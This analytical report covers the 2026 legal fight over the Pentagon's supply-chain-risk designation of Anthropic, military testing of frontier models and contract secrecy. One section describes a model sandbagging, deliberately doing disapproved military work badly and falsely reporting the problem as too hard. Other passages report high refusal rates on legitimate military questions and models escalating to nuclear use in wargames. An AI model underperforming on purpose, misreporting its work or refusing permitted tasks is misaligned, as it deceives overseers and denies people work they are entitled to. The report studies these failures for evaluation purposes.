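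That act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defense. Hegseth does not appear to have carried out the threat, so no court has had to decide whether the act can override a developer's terms of use. Anthropic might have been an easier target than some developers because its two remaining prohibitions were contract terms, which the government could have tried to strike out without making anyone retrain the model. An order to train a model for work its engineers opposed would be harder to enforce, because officials could not easily tell whether a failure was deliberate.

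Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which, read literally, would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

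The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform the same day, and other agencies soon followed. The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum Michael wrote on 2 March and a determination Hegseth made on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

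### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. One is a 2011 law on defense purchasing, which the law firm Jones Walker describes as the narrower of the two. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across federal purchasing, and challenges to designations under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March. It challenged the designation under the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit, and the designation under the 2011 law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, in a district court in San Francisco.

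The early rulings split. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the measures before her. The administration then removed the label and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war. Anthropic could therefore work with other agencies but not on Pentagon contracts, MeriTalk reported.

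On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, punished the company without first giving it a chance to respond, and misused the 2011 law. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will "sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" a national security system, and Lin saw no basis for thinking Anthropic would do so.

The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Government lawyers later argued instead that a future version might contain a hidden fault, but they did not claim that the Pentagon's audit for malicious software had found any.

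Lin also found serious procedural faults. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but his letters listed none. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

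On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the 2018-act designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the act as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The person needs no bad motive under this reading, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not use models that "remain trapped in amber".

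Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the act lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she thought Congress meant it to cover only deceptive and intentionally subversive conduct, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic met the definition of a supply-chain risk, but this is probably an error, because it contradicts her quoted words and her vote.

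| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | The 2011-law designation and the public orders of Trump and Hegseth | The 2018-act designation |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct the law covers | Covert sabotage or subversion | Manipulation that denies a product's function, whatever the motive |
| Less drastic measures | Hegseth did not properly consider them | Hegseth could make a "clean break" |
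| Notice before the penalty | Necessary, because the government showed no urgency | Unnecessary, because the government needed to move quickly |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between the two courts' decisions comes from the wording of the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the 2011 law, so each court could be right about the statute it was interpreting. They disagree more directly about free speech and advance notice, because the same Constitution governs both cases.

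The courts assigned the burden of proof differently on the free speech claim. Lin required Anthropic to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech, and she found that it had not proved this. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, which look much more like punishment than a formal purchasing decision does.

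Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's argument on this point. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon signed an agreement with it in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when he rejected the clause.

This timeline is good evidence that the refusal mattered, but weaker evidence that the publicity did not. Michael's own memorandum said that Anthropic's risk level rose partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the contractual restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but the public quarrel better explains why the government went much further than changing suppliers.

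The D.C. Circuit's view of notice is also open to question. On 18 August, five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic, the same court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese technology company, notice before labelling it a Chinese military company. In Anthropic's case, the majority accepted that the Pentagon had to act before giving notice. It also thought any error was harmless, because Anthropic had responded to the Pentagon's evidence in the spring and Hegseth had denied reconsideration on 3 June. But the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which weakens the argument that Claude was too dangerous for the Pentagon to hear from Anthropic first.

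The larger problem is that the majority's reading could cover every frontier developer, since they all shape their models through training. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than its rivals. At the May hearing, Bloomberg Government reported, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks apply equally to the models that replaced Claude, and Anthropic differed from the other developers mainly in refusing the clause.

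Thayer, who supported the government in court, accepts that judges may review national security decisions. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another vendor, but a weaker reason for a security designation, which also stops contractors from building Claude into what they sell to the Pentagon. The majority answered that examining each contractor's use of Claude would have brought "delay, expense, and uncertainty".

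On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same panel or the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny. Former national security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, Law360 reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

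Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few to base a forecast on, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December.

The other case could also continue. In April the government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. It is less clear whether the government has appealed her August judgment.

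### What the refusal cost each side

Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It projected a total loss of several billion dollars for 2026. Lin's order prevented much of this projected loss by restoring the company's access to civilian agencies and lifting the boycott.

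Some of the damage to Anthropic came before Lin issued her order. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The government replied that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her order was protecting the company by then. Anthropic has also lost the Pentagon market, including sales through integrators such as Palantir, and will probably not regain it unless it wins its appeal or the Pentagon changes its mind.

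The Pentagon had to replace Claude while its forces were using it against Iran. The 180 days allowed for the switch ran out in September, when about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had been moved, and officials expected to finish by October. That figure doesn't measure how well the new models do the work, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a comparison. The Pentagon did gain from the break, because its May agreements with eight companies made it less dependent on one frontier developer.

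Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. On 7 April the company announced a programme to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a security risk.

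Lin took the interest in Mythos and the Defense Production Act threat as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. Her inference is reasonable, because a government that expected a company to sabotage the software it supplied would be unlikely to compel deliveries from it or to test the company's newest model on sensitive networks. But the evidence is not conclusive, because a government can need a supplier it distrusts.

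### Whether other suppliers weakened their terms

Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk being designated too. It is hard to show that this fear has changed any contract yet. Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" clause in January, seven weeks before he punished Anthropic, and OpenAI and xAI had accepted it by the end of February. The designation itself therefore cannot explain their decisions, though the threat of one might have influenced OpenAI. Days after the blacklisting, OpenAI obtained tighter wording on domestic surveillance, so a supplier that had accepted the main clause could evidently still negotiate.

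Google is a more plausible case. It reached its classified agreement in late April, after the D.C. Circuit had let the designation stand, and its reported terms are weaker than OpenAI's. But Google had dropped its pledge against weapons work more than a year earlier and might have accepted the same terms anyway.

The court briefs give direct evidence of disruption and fear. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that the measures had left "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", and that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council and CCIA backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). Their members would benefit from limits on the government's power to exclude suppliers, so the associations had an interest in describing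 the harm vividly.

Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate about the risks of frontier models. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in a personal capacity, even though their employers stood to gain its business. But the employees were describing what they and their colleagues might stop saying, which doesn't show that any company removed a safety term.

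No developer appears to have said publicly that it gave up a limit because of what happened to Anthropic, and a developer that gave one up for that reason would have little reason to admit it. The September ruling probably increased the pressure to give up limits, since suppliers now know that an appeals court has upheld the exclusion of a supplier for openly insisting on restrictions. Trump's June memorandum, with its threat to end contracts, adds to that pressure. If the episode has weakened safety terms, the effect will be easiest to see when the current agreements come up for renewal.

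### Refusal in the other channels

In **commercial licensing**, a company can often refuse by letting an agreement expire. Anthropic's terms for agencies that buy through Carahsoft, for example, do not oblige it to accept another order. If a company leaves quietly, the Pentagon has little left to exclude. But a vendor that offers to renew with new restrictions is in Anthropic's position, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling covers products that reach the military inside a contractor's system. The ruling may therefore be harder on a company that wants to serve the military with conditions than on one that does not want to serve it at all.

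A supplier can refuse a demand without ending the whole relationship. Microsoft, for example, cut off some services to Unit 8200 but kept working for Israel. Once a military has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot withdraw it. In China, **civil-military fusion** also gives the state power over the developer itself, and no leading company there is known to have publicly refused the military.

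In a government laboratory, the person who objects is usually an employee. US law protects most civilian federal employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law. Soldiers must disobey a plainly illegal order but can be court-martialed for refusing a lawful one. Neither rule would help much in a dispute like Anthropic's, because the company objected to uses even where the law allowed them. An engineer who thinks a lawful project is reckless can argue, ask for other work or resign, but the laboratory keeps the model and can assign someone else.

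A laboratory that depends on a vendor can also lose access to a model because of a dispute it has no part in. Lawrence Livermore, for example, had arranged to give its staff Claude. After Trump's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Livermore, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. Nobody had accused the laboratory of misusing Claude, and its scientists had no say in the contract the Pentagon and Anthropic were disputing.

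## Who tests the models, and against what?

When the Pentagon moved its classified work from Claude to other companies' models in 2026, it had to judge whether the replacements were good enough. Their developers had already tested them, but much of that testing concerned dangers to the public, such as a model helping a customer make a weapon. A military also needs to know whether a model gives its own staff correct answers.

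### What a developer's safety tests leave out

Developers' safety tests often check whether a model refuses dangerous requests from the public. An intelligence analyst also needs a model that correctly identifies a vehicle in a blurred satellite image and indicates when the image is too unclear to identify it, and refusal tests don't measure either ability.

A developer can't test its model on secret reports or sensor readings it has never seen. Military users may be tired, hurried and unable to check an answer before they act on it. If their version of the model can search databases or send messages, a mistake may spread before anyone notices it. That mistake could end in a strike on the wrong building, a risk that few testers of civilian models have to consider.

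Published test results may not describe the model the military has. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less, so refusal tests on the commercial Claude are a poor guide to it. Much smaller changes can matter too. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast on the same 221 military questions in two modes. The model answered 58% of them when it replied immediately, but only 17% when it reasoned first.

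The instructions, documents and tools around a model can also change how it behaves. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends a separate, independent evaluation of each finished system. On that view, a good score for GPT or Gemini is not enough to approve every military tool that contains it.

### What officials said about vetting the 2025 models

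After the July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, a reporter asked the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office what it had done to establish that their models could be trusted for military work. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* quotes a defense official's emailed reply that the Pentagon "will assess both the opportunities and risks" of the models as part of the prototyping work. The official also mentioned "risk management practices" but declined to answer follow-up questions.

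The official who replied did not mention any tests the Pentagon had run before the awards. There may have been some, but the question was an obvious opportunity to mention them. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's former head of AI, called it a softball. He thought the official should simply have said that the Pentagon would work with the companies on testing and red-teaming.

OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to DefenseScoop. Anthropic gave no details of any testing for the Pentagon, but pointed to its own safety tests, an international certificate for AI management and public rankings. It said Claude ranked as the hardest model to manipulate and the least likely to invent facts. Such rankings are relevant to a military buyer, but they don't measure performance on military tasks. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI work.

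The Pentagon's best defense is that these awards were for prototypes, which are built partly to find out whether something works. This defense is weaker for Claude, because the Pentagon had already been using Claude Gov for about four months. It also depends on the Pentagon testing each prototype properly before people rely on it.

### Who can test, and who can say no

Several organisations test frontier models in the United States, but they have different purposes and most cannot stop the military from using a model.

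| Tester | What it may test | When | Whether it can block military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own models, including versions for defense | Before delivery; later only if it has access | It can withhold a model, but usually cannot stop one it has delivered |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Models in Pentagon uses | Before and after deployment | The Pentagon can decline to install a model; the office's own power over the armed services is unclear |
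| Operational test office | Major weapons programmes and others that officials designate | Mainly before full production | It can hold up a major weapon, but has no clear power over a chatbot |
| Integrator | The finished system, with its documents and tools | Before delivery and, if the contract allows, during use | It can decline to supply the system |
| Commerce Department's testing centre | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Before and after public release | No |
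| National Security Agency | Advanced hacking ability | Before release, if the developer agrees | Not under the June 2026 order that created the tests |

**The Pentagon's AI office** is the most obvious body to test frontier models for military work. The Pentagon evaluates each new version of Claude before deciding whether to install it, so it can reject a version. But the public has not seen the tests or the pass mark, and the common framework that Congress ordered is not due until June 2027. The Army's decision to block the Air Force's chatbot from its networks suggests that whoever runs a network may have more practical power than a central office.

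**The operational test office**, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is the closest of these testers to an independent judge inside the Pentagon. It has overseen weapons testing for more than four decades. Its tests are meant to establish whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specification. Federal law generally bars full production of a major weapon until its operational testing is complete and the office has reported the results.

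In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons testing office, DOT&E, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that opposed the change, says in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that this removed more than half the staff. Hegseth also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise.

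*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the effects a year later. It reports that the cuts left the testing office less able to oversee the 173 weapons programmes on its list in 2025. The remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, including some in unfamiliar fields. These staff, who had reason to dislike the cuts but also did the work themselves, told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

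The office may not oversee frontier models. It must oversee programmes above certain cost thresholds, plus any that it or the defense secretary designates as major. An AI agreement capped at $200 million would probably need such a designation to qualify, and a chatbot subscription has no production stage for the office to delay. GAO also asked whether Congress needs explicit rules to ensure that the office oversees classified and smaller programmes. Frontier models on classified networks could fall into both groups.

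**Integrators** such as Palantir connect the model to the documents and tools that soldiers use, so they are well placed to test the finished system, but they also want to sell it. Their duty to test it depends on the contract, and they do not appear to have published any test results for frontier models on classified networks.

**The Commerce Department's testing centre**, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In May 2026 the centre announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements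 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

CIO Dive reported that the centre can keep assessing these models after deployment, and Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the new agreements allow tests in classified environments. But all the centre's agreements are voluntary. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists working with the Pentagon on evaluation methods among the centre's duties, but lists no power to keep a model off a military network.

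The centre's work with the testing company Scale AI shows that its purpose is far from measuring military fitness. They developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognised that the information could be dangerous. The Commerce Department may treat an accurate answer as a warning that the model could help an amateur poisoner, but a Pentagon chemist studying how to protect troops would want the same answer to be accurate.

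**The National Security Agency** gained a testing role in June 2026. President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The agency's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order forbids using this process to create a compulsory licence. In August the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

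The agency therefore helps set the classified standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. That would be an improvement, and the centres could also test models for particular military jobs. But they work under contract to the Pentagon, so they would be less independent of it than of the developers.

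### What models know about war, and what they refuse to discuss

The published tests closest to military work are mostly small academic or commercial projects. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. AI models drafted the questions and people checked them. Of the 21 models tested, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o did best, with average scores of 95.4%, and Mistral 7B was among the weakest at 81.1%. Even strong models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning.

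One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. Most of the models could evidently pick out rules like this one, but the question supplies the number of likely deaths and describes the target as significant. In a real operation, making those estimates is often the hardest part. Most of the models were small or old, so the scores probably understate what the best current models know.

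Sound tests are difficult to write. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) generated 8,163 questions from US military doctrine and defense news, then had GPT-5 check them. GPT-5 rejected about two-thirds because they were unclear or the source did not support the answer, leaving 2,638. It will have made some mistakes, but without such a check the researchers would have graded models against many faulty questions. The test uses only public documents, so it measures something like textbook knowledge.

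Models vary far more in their refusals than in their knowledge. FitzGerald and colleagues used 221 questions written by US Army veterans, one of whom had spent 20 years in special forces. The questions were realistic ones that soldiers would commonly ask but that a model might classify as unsafe.

| Public model | Share of the 221 questions answered | Share refused outright |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
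| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |

(The remaining replies were evasive or blank, or the model said that it lacked the information.)

These figures support Emil Michael's fear that a model might refuse a legitimate request during an operation. They do not show how often that would happen, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. The models were public versions, not ones adapted for the military. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if general ones look unsuitable. Their main measure was whether a model answered, so a confident wrong answer would count as a success.

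Johns and colleagues found that refusals were rare, but they had removed violent wording from their questions to avoid setting off safety filters, so their result is compatible with that of the veterans' test. A vendor could cite their test to show that its model hardly ever refuses, and a critic could cite the veterans' test to show the opposite. The Pentagon would learn more by testing models on a random sample of the questions its own staff ask.

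Intelligence analysis appears to have no comparable public test, although it is one of the main uses of these models. A realistic test would need secret reports whose correct interpretation later became clear, and few outsiders could see those reports.

### Models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have done more work on how models behave in a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate an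 accident.

Claude escalated to tactical nuclear weapons or beyond in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Both sides made nuclear signals short of an attack, such as alerts, in 95% of games. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when simulated accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model made a concession, even when losing.

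GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it far more cautious than it was under a deadline.

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, ran a much larger test with a simpler format. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them on escalation. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, then gave every version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

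In the escalation scenarios, the models had five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM, but every model chose actual use in under 2% of answers. The average rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, which may reflect real differences between the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias.

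The inconsistency of the answers is more worrying. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. But the most consistent model on escalation, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often.

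Both studies tested GPT-5.2, and it looks much more dangerous in Payne's. The figures are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to escalate in a game but only one in a multiple-choice question. But a buyer who read only one study would form a very different opinion of the model depending on which one it was.

Neither study put people through the same scenarios, so neither can show whether the models are more reckless than human leaders. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame of a US-China conflict in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. None of these experiments tested a military's own version of a model, and developers have since released newer models. The experiments are good evidence that the Pentagon should test a planning tool repeatedly and under time pressure, but weaker evidence about what any tool now in service would recommend.

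### A fault that a task test can miss

All these tests assume that a model is trying to do the task. A model that had learned in training to disapprove of some kinds of military work might instead do that work badly without saying so. For example, it might abandon a working solution and then report that the problem was too hard.

A tester who had given GPT-6 Astra only the safety version would have seen a score of about 10% and might have concluded that the tasks were hard. A refusal test would also have missed the problem, because the model did not refuse. OpenAI could measure the gap because it had a second score to compare with the first.

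Comparing two scores would reveal more than a single score. The Pentagon could give a model the same transport problem twice, describing the cargo first as food for refugees and then as artillery shells. If the plan for the shells was consistently worse, testers would know that something besides ability was affecting the model's performance. Developers train models to be cautious about violence, so military work is a sensible place to look for this fault.

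### How much testing should come before use

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the Pentagon should hold frontier models to the standards it has long applied to weapons. She told DefenseScoop that independent assessment of a company's claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. Such assessments usually take far longer than the Pentagon spent on the 2025 awards. Based on published evaluations, she expected the four companies' models to miss the usual defense thresholds for critical work.

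Khlaaf argues that experimenting with models is risky even in office work. A model that summarises reports or processes data may introduce small errors, which can accumulate and eventually reach someone choosing a target. Experiments that train a model on secret data can also leak that data. She also warns that a model may contain a hidden fault that appears only in particular circumstances. This danger is real, but it also limits her own remedy, since even a long test might never produce those circumstances.

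Hegseth gives more weight to the harm caused by delay. He justified the cuts to the test office by saying that its redundant work slowed the delivery of good systems to troops, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). He also favoured speed in his January 2026 memorandum. The defense official who answered DefenseScoop likewise described managing risk throughout a system's life instead of settling it in advance.

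Militaries have good reasons to test models while using them. Frontier models change so quickly that a year-long assessment might approve one that its developer had already replaced. Users also find faults that no tester thought of. And a ban may not stop people from using AI. Shanahan said he was sure that Pentagon staff were already using commercial models without permission. If so, an approved and monitored tool could be safer.

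Weapons-grade assurance is probably impossible for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything it might do. It is more realistic for a system with one job. For example, testers can measure how often a tool misidentifies vehicles, compare that error rate with that of trained analysts and set a maximum. Khlaaf's standard therefore works best if the Pentagon approves particular uses and does not treat approval of a model as permission for every use.

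Continuous testing requires people to collect reports of failures and someone with the authority to withdraw a system. The Pentagon has been adopting models faster while cutting the office with the most experience of this work. Without enough testers, faster adoption means that models are used untested for longer. The office's staff also told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests.

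Shanahan's position is more convincing than either extreme. He was happy for officials to "play around" with the models, but said operational use required confidence based on both the companies' tests and the government's. The Pentagon can reasonably learn from mistakes as they occur when a tool drafts routine letters, but the first mistake by a tool that recommends targets may kill someone, so most of the testing has to happen before it is used.

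Hegseth's goal of fielding new models within 30 days of release need not rule this out. A month is too short to design a good military test, but it may be long enough to run an existing one on a new model. The Pentagon would need to prepare in advance the questions, answers and pass marks for each important use, and keep them secret so that developers could not train models on them.

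## What secrecy conceals, and who is allowed to red-team

The Pentagon has good reason to hide its test questions from developers. But secrecy can also hide a model's faults from the people who could fix them. How serious this is depends on what officials and companies keep secret, and from whom.

### Three kinds of secrecy

Military classification is the strictest form of secrecy. Officials classify information when they judge that releasing it would damage national security, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may then see it. On a classified network, classification can cover users' questions, the documents they give the model and its answers. It shuts out the public, most of a developer's staff and often other agencies. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings but cannot discuss them in public.

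Commercial confidentiality protects a company's trade secrets and business terms, which the government may know as the customer but withhold from journalists and competitors. Developers also keep some things from everyone outside the company. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" setting out the values it wants Claude to follow, but the magazine Reason reports that the company has not disclosed the modified versions for its government models. A policy researcher told Reason that xAI had released "startlingly little documentation" on its models' values. Without such documents, an outsider who saw a government model help plan an attack could not tell whether its training had failed or had worked as intended.

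Other transaction agreements are hard to track because they fall outside the main purchasing rules and so do not appear on USASpending.gov, a public database of federal spending, according to the journalist Jack Poulson in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Another federal database listed many of them, but in late February 2026 its website began redirecting visitors to a system that requires an account. Anyone can still register, so the change mainly shuts out people who don't know what to search for. Poulson found an almost unnoticed $3.5 million OpenAI contract for "AI platform training" at Cyber Command, which was the company's largest public payout from the federal government.

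The records can also mislead people who do find them. HigherGov, a website that republishes federal contract data, lists OpenAI's 2025 agreement as worth up to $1,999,999, although the same page reproduces the Pentagon's announcement of $200 million. Poulson describes the smaller figure as roughly what the Pentagon had committed to pay so far. A congressional aide who saw only the smaller figure would think the project was a hundredth of its possible size.

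Ordinary contracts can also disappear from public view. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* reports that the Pentagon deleted the public records of about $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including a $142 million contract under Project Maven. A defense official justified the deletion by citing national-security exceptions in the purchasing rules. Government laboratories can also withhold information. The Air Force Research Laboratory answered a request for records of its work with a generative AI company by releasing many pages that were completely blacked out, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test*.

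| Channel | What keeps information secret | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contracting | Classification, commercial confidentiality and thin reporting on other transaction agreements | The public; most legislators and other agencies; often the developer, once the model is in use |
| Commercial licensing | Mainly commercial confidentiality | The public and competitors; for open-weight models, also the developer |
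| Government laboratory | Classification and internal restrictions | The public, other agencies and usually the original developer |
| Civil-military fusion | State secrecy and unpublished contracts | The public, foreign researchers and often the developer |

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The Intercept sued the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but allows agencies to withhold classified material and confidential commercial information. It worked with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* describes as the first nonprofit to bring lawsuits to make AI development safer. They obtained more than 400 pages on the 2025 awards and later amendments, many heavily redacted.

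The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes one of these documents, amendment P00003 to OpenAI's agreement. The amendment required OpenAI, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", meaning models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, executed documents, not drafts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicated that the company had agreed to version P00003 that day.

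The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. OpenAI said the document seemed to be an early Pentagon draft. It said it had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

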